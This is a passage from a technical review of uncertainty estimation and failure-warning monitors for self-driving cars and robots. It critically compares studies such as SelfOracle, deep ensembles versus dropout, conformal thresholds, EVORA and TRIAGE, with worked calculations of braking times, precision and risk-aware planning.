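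*LSRE* (2025) recognises risky traffic situations and filters its alarms with hysteresis, which generally means that an alarm switches on at one level and off only at a lower one. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, the filter cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. The driving included no hazards, so this test couldn't measure how much the filter delays a justified alarm.

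### Braking in time

A vehicle with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If a delay t_d passes between the alarm and the braking, the alarm must come at least

t = t_d + v/(2a)

before the vehicle would have reached the obstacle. For a car at 30 mph with a delay of 0.5 seconds, this is about 1.5 seconds on a dry road (a = 7 m/s²) and 2.4 seconds if the road offers half the grip. A person who first has to take the wheel needs longer.

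*Dual Stress* (2026) tested whether braking at an alarm prevents collisions, using a monitor that receives the measured states of the vehicle and the obstacles instead of camera images. Braking at the alarm avoided 82 of 85 collisions. The team had not yet run a control in which the vehicle brakes just as hard at moments without an alarm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the timing.

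### When failures are rare

Suppose researchers divide a little over eight hours of robot driving into 10,000 three-second windows, 50 of which precede a failure. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% correctly flags 45 of those 50 windows, but it also flags about 498 of the 9,950 safe ones. Only 8% of its alarms are correct, and a false alarm occurs about once a minute.

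If p is the share of unsafe windows, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms, or precision, is

precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall to 0.45% for half of the alarms to be correct. A test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe windows would not reveal the problem, because the detector would have a precision of 95% even at its current false-alarm rate.

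### SelfOracle in bad weather

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a simulator from the online school Udacity, with three driving networks on three tracks. The networks had learned to steer in good weather. The team then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, separately and in combination, and recorded when the car crashed or left the road. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

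The best autoencoder detected 405 of 526 failures (77%) with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. It also raised 1,027 false alarms, so 28% of its alarms were correct. About 6% of the windows preceded a failure, a far higher share than in ordinary driving. The area under the ROC curve was 0.92, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to the average precision described earlier, was only 0.32.

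The threshold worked as intended in good weather, with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. In the altered conditions, the rate rose to 11.9%, even though the calculation counts only windows that did not precede a failure. With the stricter 1% setting, the rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. Rain made the images harder to reconstruct even when the driving network could handle it.

Good ranking does not guarantee a good threshold either. A version of SelfOracle that predicted each image from the previous ones had a ROC area of 0.915, nearly the same as the best autoencoder's. But it caught only 10% of the failures with the 5% setting, because its threshold was far too high for the altered conditions.

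SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to them. Stocco and colleagues warn that the test itself may explain this result, because the weather on their tracks changed gradually and was unusual most of the time. Rain could therefore trigger an alarm and, seconds later, cause a failure that the alarm only appeared to predict.

### Dropout before a crash

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) measured the driving network's own uncertainty in the same simulator. They ran each image through the network 128 times with dropout. One version of the network predicted the steering angle as a number. The other chose among 200 narrow ranges of angles, so they could calculate mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy.

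The team labelled 200 of the predicted angles by hand as safe or unsafe. The variance of the numerical version separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, compared with 0.77 for the mutual information of the other version. The team then let the car drive until it crashed. Mutual information three seconds before the crash gave a detection rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. These figures may be optimistic because the team used the recorded crashes to choose the three-second interval and the threshold.

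In the first five crashes, the score first passed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact and peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before it. At around 15 mph, even a 3.5-second warning left time to brake. However, the score is also above the threshold in 28% of safe moments, so it can easily cross the threshold by chance in the seconds before a crash.

The table applies the reported rates to the 10,000 windows of the earlier example. The two studies defined their windows differently, so the comparison is rough:

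| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 90% | 5% | 45 | 498 |
| SelfOracle, 5% setting | 77% | 12% | 38 | 1,181 |
| SelfOracle, 1% setting | 56% | 5% | 28 | 521 |
| Mutual information with dropout | 73% | 28% | 37 | 2,786 |

### Guarantees from repeated simulation

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) later tested a car that acts on its uncertainty. They used the simulator CARLA and placed a stationary car 40 m ahead. They drew many settings of the network's weights and calculated the share that gave a steering command close to the chosen one. When this share fell below 70%, the car slowed down and alerted the operator, and below 60%, it braked and asked the operator to take over. High mutual information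 alone also slowed the car down.

In unfamiliar conditions, the share of safe runs rose from 0% without these rules to 90% with them. In the familiar scenario, the car stayed safe and never stopped to ask for help. The recorded training data included a road with a stationary vehicle, so the obstacle was already familiar. The team also recommends choosing the thresholds after watching how the uncertainty changes as the car approaches the obstacle, which is impossible for unforeseen obstacles.

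The statistical guarantee concerns the number of simulated runs. If γ is the accepted chance that the estimated probability of safety is off by more than θ, the required number of runs is

n > log(2/γ) / (2θ²).

Keeping the error within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 738 samples. A failure rate of 0.5% would call for an error of at most 0.1 points, which requires about 1.8 million samples at the same confidence.

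The guarantee covers only the mix of situations in the simulation. Michelmore and colleagues also drove a dropout network through a roundabout in different weather. Its estimated probability of safety fell from 87% to 58% when they included rain. Both estimates can be accurate to within 5 points because they describe different mixes of weather, but neither applies to a roundabout with an obstacle that wasn't simulated, such as a fallen ladder.

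### Ensembles and dropout on 265 failures

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of dropout and deep ensembles as alarms for unsafe driving. The study used the Udacity simulator and DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues' convolutional steering network. The network was trained on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving at up to 30 mph. Leaving the road counted as a failure.

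The team used 265 failures from three existing collections of simulated drives. In the first, severe weather and darkness made the car fail. In the second, the rain, fog and snow were milder. In the third, the weather was sunny but the driving networks were faulty versions of DAVE-2, made by deliberately introducing typical training mistakes.

The uncertainty score was the variance of the predicted steering angles across dropout runs or ensemble members. None of the networks had a variance output, so the score measured only disagreement among the predictions. The team tried dropout rates from 5% to 35% with 2 to 128 runs, and ensembles of 2 to 120 networks that started from different random weights. They took the highest score in each window, fitted a gamma distribution to scores from normal driving, and looked for alarms one, two and three seconds before each failure.

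The table averages the results over the three warning times. Recall is the share of failures detected:

| Method | Severe weather: precision, recall | Mild weather: precision, recall | Faulty networks: precision, recall | Average: precision, recall | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 22%, 96% | 26%, 83% | 63%, 95% | 37%, 92% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42%, 100% | 91%, 89% | 100%, 92% | 78%, 94% | 2.5 ms |
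| Ensemble of 10 | 42%, 100% | 96%, 92% | 100%, 95% | 79%, 96% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 100% | 91%, 90% | 98%, 93% | 96%, 94% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 72%, 95% | 44%, 84% | 65%, 57% | 60%, 79% | 12.8 ms |

Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, but this is true only in some of the tests. In severe weather, more than half of the alarms from the ensemble of five were false. The ensemble of 50 raised no false alarms in severe weather but did raise some in mild weather. Dropout caught nearly as many failures as the ensembles but raised many more false alarms, and increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 did not help.

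Measuring disagreement had an advantage with the faulty networks. The ensembles detected at least 92% of these networks' failures, while SelfOracle detected only 57% because the sunny images looked familiar and the fault lay in the network.

Warnings were less reliable the further ahead of the failure they came. The ensemble of five caught every failure one second ahead, 97% two seconds ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. In mild weather, it caught only 70% three seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in this simulator, which reported that three seconds are enough to prevent a failure at 30 mph.

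An ensemble of five networks took less time than 32 dropout runs, with the team running all five at once on a 16-thread desktop processor. Each network takes up about 4.7 MB. Larger networks would narrow this speed advantage on a small robot, because they would no longer fit in memory together.

### From bad weather to an unseen obstacle

The study did not include obstacles or real roads. Bad weather changes the whole image and usually lasts for many seconds, which gives the predictions of an ensemble time to diverge. But a cone in the road changes only a few pixels at first. In the model-car experiments by Lee and colleagues, a dropout network that received the whole image first warned of real objects when the car was less than a metre away.

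The networks had also learned only to follow the road, so they may all ignore a cone and agree on the steering. Leaving the road, by contrast, involves a steering error, and several networks are likely to make different errors.

Even if the detection and false-alarm rates carried over, the precision figures would not, because failures were so common in the altered drives. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the false alarms come from normal or altered driving. The team reported each method's results at the threshold that worked best on these failures, an advantage that a robot facing an unknown obstacle would not have.

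A detector that raises no false alarms in a short test may still raise many on the road. If it raises none in 300 independent safe windows, its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, because a detector with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of the same result. In the example with 10,000 windows, 50 of them unsafe, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms.

An uncertainty score should also do better than simpler signals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) tested this on a network that plans a car's path. A monitor trained on the planner's internal features predicted large planning errors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.868, while a monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Grewal and colleagues made no such comparison. Sharp bends may predict both disagreement and leaving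 the road, so the steering angle alone might be a useful alarm.

### Conformal thresholds

Fitting a gamma distribution works only if the scores follow one. Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming any particular distribution. The robot completes n safe runs, and the software records the highest score in each. For a false-alarm rate of at most δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where

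k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With 20 runs and δ = 10%, k is 19. If the next safe run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 21 old and new values. It triggers an alarm only at rank 20 or 21, with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 runs, and a rate of at most 0.5% requires at least 199.

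The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of calibration runs that the robot might have made. About 7% of sets of 20 runs will give a true false-alarm rate above 20%. Each run should count only once, because successive frames look alike, and a thousand frames from one drive provide much less information about the next drive than a thousand drives would.

The guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate. A detector that outputs random numbers would also satisfy it, but would miss about 90% of failures. Calibrating on failed runs could also limit missed failures, but only for the kinds of failure recorded in those runs.

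The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. The calculation requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. If someone paints the corridor green and every score rises, the runs are no longer exchangeable, and the robot may raise an alarm on every new run. The same kind of change raised SelfOracle's false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 5.2%, although its threshold was not conformal.

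Adaptive versions move the threshold as errors accumulate, which can restore the average error rate after a lasting change such as the paint. They need prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, and they help little with a cone that the robot meets only once.

### Disagreement in larger robot policies

Conformal thresholds are attractive for large robot policies because they can be set using only successful runs. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, develops robot-arm monitors that require no recorded failures, including one that checks whether successive planned movements are consistent. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on a real arm to set their thresholds, following an earlier version of Agia's work.

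A flow-based policy starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a planned movement. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, the direction and amount by which to change the current numbers. Different noise can lead to different valid movements, such as passing an object on the left or on the right. Two copies of a policy that have both learned these options could therefore produce very different movements even when epistemic uncertainty is low.

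Römer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the velocities u₁ and u₂ of the two copies at the same intermediate point x. They prove that, under certain conditions, the difference between the two distributions of movements is

D = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] · E‖u₁(x) − u₂(x)‖² ds,

where s runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished movement), E is the average over points along the first copy's path, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The weight s/(1 − s) is 1 halfway through and 9 at s = 0.9, so differences late in the process count most. In practice, the software adds up the weighted differences over ten steps.

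The team fine-tuned two copies of each pretrained policy and tested failure detection on two simulated benchmarks and a real arm that handled bowls and toy bricks. The tests introduced changes such as new object layouts, camera positions and background objects. The disagreement score correctly raised no alarm in 81% of the successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two novelty detectors, which only measured how unusual the robot's observations were. Many of the changes were harmless to the policy, but the novelty detectors still responded to them.

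Balanced accuracy, the mean of the percentages of successful and failed runs classified correctly, was 72% for disagreement and 64% for the better novelty detector. If these averages cover the same runs, disagreement detected about 63% of the failures and the novelty detector about 70%, so disagreement scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms.

On the real arm, the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each planning step, about half the policy's usual time. Four copies raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. Randomly altering the weights of one policy instead of training a second added only 29 milliseconds and reached 68%. None of these tests involved a moving robot that had to stop before an obstacle.

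### Judging a robot by its progress

An alarm can also monitor how the robot moves instead of the network's uncertainty. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this to simulated agents that follow written instructions to reach an object. A general-purpose model that accepts images and text, such as GPT-4o, chooses each movement. GroundControl predicts the distance to the goal from the agent's recent progress and measures how far the true distance differs from the prediction. It combines this with the model's confidence in each action and with signs of trouble such as detours and repeated reversals.

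Darabi and colleagues ranked 300 episodes by this score and calculated the failure rate among the most trusted 10%, 20% and so on. With GPT-4o, the average of these failure rates was only 0.2 percentage points higher than with a perfect ranking. It was 19 points higher for a score based on the variety of the agent's actions and 28 points higher for random numbers.

This is much weaker evidence of early warning than it appears. The team calculated the score after each episode had ended, and a quarter of the score's weight depends on how much closer the agent got to its goal by the end. An episode counts as a success if the agent gets within 1 m of the goal. An agent that starts 5 m away and finishes at 0.5 m gets 0.1 on that part of the score, and one that finishes at 4 m gets 0.8, so the score already reflects much of the outcome it is meant to predict. Darabi and colleagues propose a version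 that could stop or redirect an agent during an episode, but they did not test it.

One comparison score used adaptive conformal inference and ranked the episodes worse than random numbers did. It measured how well a straight-line extrapolation predicted the next distance to the goal. An agent stuck against a wall stays at the same distance, which is easy to predict, so some failures may have received scores typical of routine driving. This result is only weak evidence about conformal thresholds, because they depend on the score they are applied to.

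Progress towards a goal is also a poor way to detect an unseen obstacle, because a robot driving straight at a cone on the way to its goal makes steady progress until it hits the cone.

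## Acting on each kind of uncertainty

An alarm usually triggers a single response, such as braking. A robot with separate estimates of noise and missing knowledge could respond differently to each, but few experiments have tested whether this works better than acting on their sum.

The argument for separate responses is that the robot can still use an estimate when the only problem is noise. Suppose the corridor robot estimates in dim light that a wall is 2 m away, give or take 0.5 m. If it learned that margin from many similar images, it can slow down or keep an extra half metre clear. In front of a cone, the training data supports neither the distance nor the margin, so the extra half metre may be far too little. The robot would do better to avoid the area, switch to a planner that doesn't depend on the network, or ask a person. It can't distinguish the two cases from the total variance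 alone. The total was 104 when the five steering networks disagreed about the cone, but very noisy training data could produce the same total with no disagreement.

*The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026) similarly argues that a robot building a map can move its sensors if the uncertainty comes from too little overlap between views. In *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025), the robot filters predicted risks by each of the two estimates separately and uses only those that pass both filters.

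### EVORA: slippery ground and unfamiliar ground

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) describes an off-road planner that treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Its network predicts traction, the robot's actual speed divided by its commanded speed, from a patch of a map that records the ground's height and type, such as grass or dirt. Traction is 1 on firm ground and 0 when the robot is stuck. Outdoors, another network identifies the terrain types in camera images, and software projects them onto laser measurements. Nobody has to label traction by hand, because the robot records both speeds while someone drives it.

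Two bushes can look the same even though one gives way and the other stops the robot. The traction network therefore outputs a probability for each of a range of traction values, and this distribution represents the aleatoric uncertainty. It can have two peaks, whereas a network that outputs an ordinary variance can only describe a bell curve. To measure epistemic uncertainty, another network estimates the probability density of the traction network's internal features. Ground counts as unfamiliar if the density of its features falls below a threshold.

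To handle noise, the planner assumes poor traction, though not the worst possible. It uses the average over the worst share α of the distribution, a quantity called the conditional value at risk. Suppose a robot with a commanded speed of 1 m/s could cross 5 m of bushes, where traction is 0.9 with a probability of 70% and 0.2 with a probability of 30%:

| Assumption | Traction | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
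| No slip | 1.00 | 5.0 s |
| Average traction | 0.69 | 7.2 s |
| Average of the worst 80% | 0.64 | 7.8 s |
| Average of the worst 40% | 0.38 | 13.3 s |

If a detour over firm ground takes 10 seconds, a planner that assumes average traction drives through the bushes, while one that assumes the worst 40% of traction values goes around. If the detour takes 20 seconds, both drive through the bushes. The planner handles unfamiliar ground differently, by adding a large penalty to any path that crosses it, whatever traction the network predicts there.

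Cai and colleagues tested the response to noise in a simulated arena where the planner was given the true traction distributions, so no knowledge was missing. With a suitable α, their risk-aware planner outperformed planners that assumed no slip or average traction. But in the hardest setting, with 70% vegetation, a planner that assumed no slip and stayed out of the vegetation had the highest success rate. The risk-aware planner could reach the goal faster, but it failed more often. In that setting, avoidance was the safer response to noise too, although the argument above recommends it only for missing knowledge.

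On a physical model car that drove laps around artificial vegetation, the planner with α = 80% finished all five trials and had the best times. The planner that assumed average traction always turned too late to take the shortcut.

The team trained the network on data from one forest and simulated a robot in another. They compared a planner that used only the aleatoric estimate with one that also used the epistemic estimate to avoid unfamiliar ground. Every version planned for the worst 20% of the traction distribution. Avoiding unfamiliar ground raised the success rate by up to 30%, but the robot took longer to arrive. The team then repeated the comparison on Spot, a four-legged robot, with a network trained on five minutes of walking. Using only the aleatoric estimate, Spot got stuck among vegetation taller than any in its training data, and a person had to steer it free. When it also avoided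 unfamiliar ground, it needed no help and arrived sooner, though each version made only six trips. The team did not test a planner that avoided unfamiliar ground but ignored noise.

No planner in the study acted on the sum of the two estimates. The closest was a version in the forest simulation that treated unfamiliar ground as having zero traction. It succeeded about as often as the version that handled the two estimates separately, with a penalty for unfamiliar ground, but it took longer to reach the goal.

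EVORA itself mixes the two to some extent. The traction distribution that the planner uses is

p = (n₀p₀ + n·p̂) / (n₀ + n),

where p̂ is the network's prediction, p₀ is a flat distribution, n₀ is a constant and n is proportional to the feature density. As the density falls towards zero, p becomes flat, and the worst 40% of a flat distribution averages 0.2. The planner would therefore treat completely unfamiliar ground as very slippery even without the penalty.

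The system depends on the network that labels the camera images, and Cai and colleagues warn that it may fail where scenes look too different from the training data. If that network labelled a cone as grass, only the cone's height could make its patch of the map look unusual.

### Switching to a cautious planner

In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that changes its behaviour among pedestrians when its policy is uncertain. The policy received each person's position, velocity and radius instead of camera images, and it learned to move around a single pedestrian. They then tested it by adding noise to these observations, distorting the robot's commands, making people walk faster or adding more people.

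When the robot's uncertainty is high, it switches to Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, a conventional method that calculates a safe velocity from the positions and velocities of everyone nearby. For extra caution, it treats each person as 1.5 times their real size. The team preferred this method to braking because a slow robot isn't always safe when people move fast.

The switch happens when a person is close and one of two scores passes a threshold. One is the epistemic estimate for the robot's heading, and the other is a general score from the network's features that does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate plays no part in the rule. The table shows the percentage of collisions that switching prevented:

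| Change from training | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 100 | 79 |
| Distorted commands | 6 | 0 |
| Faster people | 56 | 16 |
| More people | 81 | 59 |

Distorted commands were the hardest case, probably because the cautious planner's commands suffered the same distortion.

The good result with noisy observations may be partly due to poor separation between the two kinds of uncertainty. Observation noise should mainly raise the aleatoric estimate, but with dropout the epistemic estimate for the heading rose about 3.5 times as fast as the aleatoric one, relative to their normal values. Flögel and colleagues explain that noisy observations were also unlike the simple training scenes. An epistemic estimate that did not respond to noise might have missed some of these collisions. The team also set the thresholds by studying the same kinds of change, which would not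 be possible for an unforeseen change.

### Asking a person for help

A robot that asks for help has a stronger reason to ignore aleatoric uncertainty, because needless questions take up someone's time. In *RE-MOVE*, Chakraborty, Weerakoon and colleagues (2023) consider a policy that learns from demonstrations and outputs a probability for each action. Where the demonstrations took several routes from the same place, the probability is spread across several actions, so the entropy is high even though the place is familiar and every route works. A robot that asked for help whenever the entropy rose would stop at every such place.

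Chakraborty and colleagues use mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, to decide when to stop the robot. At a fork, mutual information stays at zero if all the networks give left and right equal probabilities. An algorithm stops the robot when it detects a sudden rise in this score. A person then types an instruction, and a language model such as GPT-3.5 turns it into a list of movements.

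One of their tests resembles the problem of detecting unseen obstacles. In a simulated grid world, they trained a convolutional policy on pictures of its immediate surroundings, none of which contained an obstacle. When the robot later came near an obstacle, the dropout estimate of uncertainty rose to between 10 and 50 times its usual value. The obstacles were black shapes in a very simple picture, so a cone in a real corridor would be harder to detect.

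The policy's input mattered as well as the uncertainty estimate. One version of the policy received a description of the whole grid instead of pictures. Its uncertainty was high from the start, when the robot was far from any obstacle, and briefly fell when the robot got close, so a request for help would have come at the wrong time.

The real robot used a laser scanner instead of a camera. The team tested it in rooms where a hanging tablecloth looked solid to the laser although the robot could push through it. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the goal without a collision:

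| Room | Conventional laser planner | Learned policy, no help | Learned policy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles with free space between them | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Covered table with free space around it | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Only route leads through the tablecloth | 0 | 10 | 80 |

Getting help made the learned policy far more reliable, but where there was free space, the conventional planner did at least as well without help. The experiment compares asking for help with not asking, so it doesn't show how many unnecessary questions the robot avoided by using mutual information instead of total entropy.

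### Epistemic, aleatoric or both under image noise

*Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that use one kind of uncertainty with an agent that uses both. The simulated agent follows written instructions through scanned buildings. It uses colour and depth images to build a map of tens of thousands of small 3D blobs, each with a position, size, colour and meaning. The agent estimates three uncertainties for each blob. Geometric uncertainty measures how much the blob's position and size could vary, and semantic uncertainty measures how much its meaning could vary. Appearance uncertainty measures how strongly small changes to the blob affect an image rendered from the map.

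Gao and colleagues interpret the first two as epistemic, because more views could reduce them, and the third as aleatoric, because they regard it as part of the measurement. The third label is open to dispute because appearance uncertainty comes from Fisher information, and in statistics a high value normally means that the data determine a parameter well.

The team added increasing amounts of noise to the colour images and measured the percentage of instructions that each agent completed:

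| Uncertainty used | No noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic only | 77.05 | 76.78 | 76.53 | 75.93 |
| Aleatoric only | 76.86 | 76.80 | 76.77 | 76.81 |
| Both | 78.32 | 78.09 | 78.12 | 77.98 |

Without noise, an agent with the same map but no uncertainty estimates completed 76.21%, so using both kinds added 2.1 percentage points. At 30% noise, the epistemic-only agent's success rate had fallen by 1.1 points, the combined agent's by 0.3 and the aleatoric-only agent's by almost nothing. Gao and colleagues take this pattern as support for their labels. The support is weak because the table reports success rates, not the estimates themselves, and an agent that made little use of its appearance estimate could be just as stable.

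The combined agent also gives the three values to a neural network as separate inputs, and the network learns how to use them. The experiment shows a small benefit from having both kinds of information, but it doesn't test whether keeping them separate works better than adding them up.

The effect was much larger in ten visually complex scenes that the team selected. When the team set the three uncertainties to zero in the trained agent, it succeeded in two scenes instead of all ten. This probably overstates the value of the uncertainties, because the agent had learned to rely on them as inputs.

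### A direct test on a robot arm

*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares using a different response for each kind of uncertainty with using the same response for both. The tests use a simulated robot arm instead of a navigation robot. The aleatoric score measures how far the sensor readings lie from normal readings, and when it is high, the software averages five fresh readings. The epistemic score measures how badly an ensemble of five networks predicts the next reading, and when it is high, the software reduces the arm's commands by 30%. The comparison version applies both responses whenever either score is high.

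When the sensors were noisy and the physics was altered, both at once, the arm succeeded in 80.4% of attempts with matched responses, 59.4% with the shared response and 44.6% with neither. When only the physics changed, the shared response did worse than leaving the policy unchanged, so an unnecessary correction can do harm.

This is the clearest evidence for responding to each kind of uncertainty separately, but the shared version is not the best way to use total uncertainty. A single response tuned to the sum of the two scores might have done better than two responses at once. The fresh readings also came from the simulator, which could measure the same instant five times. A real robot would need another way to remove noise.

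Kumar and colleagues' aleatoric score is a Mahalanobis distance, which other researchers use to detect unfamiliar images. The aleatoric label would cause a problem if a camera-driven robot calculated this score from image features. An unfamiliar cone could raise the score, and the robot would respond by taking more pictures of the cone.

### When the total is enough

A robot that can only stop or continue may not need to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a collision, 10 for stopping and zero for driving on safely. If ten collision networks all output 0.3, driving on has an expected penalty of 30, so the robot should stop. If three output 1 and seven output 0, the average is still 0.3, so the robot should again stop. The uncertainty is entirely aleatoric in the first case and entirely epistemic in the second, but the decision depends only on the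 average. The student racing car likewise slows down in response to a single entropy value.

*EnDfuser*, a simulated car with a camera and a laser scanner, uses an equally simple rule. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) have one network generate 128 possible paths from different random noise. The car brakes if the variance of the speeds in these paths passes a threshold. The team acknowledges that this variance cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Of the 100 most uncertain moments they examined, 83 involved other road users, whose movements are partly unpredictable however much training data the network has.

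The rule had little effect. On one benchmark, it raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1. This score combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations. On a benchmark with denser traffic, the car hit fewer vehicles, but the score fell from 62.6 to 61.9 because the car ran out of time more often. The 1.7-point gain on the first benchmark could easily be chance, since each version was evaluated 27 times and scores varied by 4 to 6 points between repeated evaluations. The team also reported the best of several thresholds. Lowering the car's speed everywhere produced a similar gain on the first benchmark, though with more timeouts.

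Separating the two kinds of uncertainty becomes useful when the robot has a third option besides stopping and driving on. Suppose it can creep forward for a second look at a penalty of 2, and the new image reveals which of the ten networks are right. When three output 1 and seven output 0, there is a 30% chance that the robot will have to stop after looking, so the expected penalty is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, compared with 10 for stopping at once. When all ten output 0.3 and another image would be just as ambiguous, looking and then stopping has a total penalty of 12, so the robot should stop immediately. If all ten networks miss the cone and output 0.01, driving on has an expected penalty of only 1, so the robot drives on without a second look.
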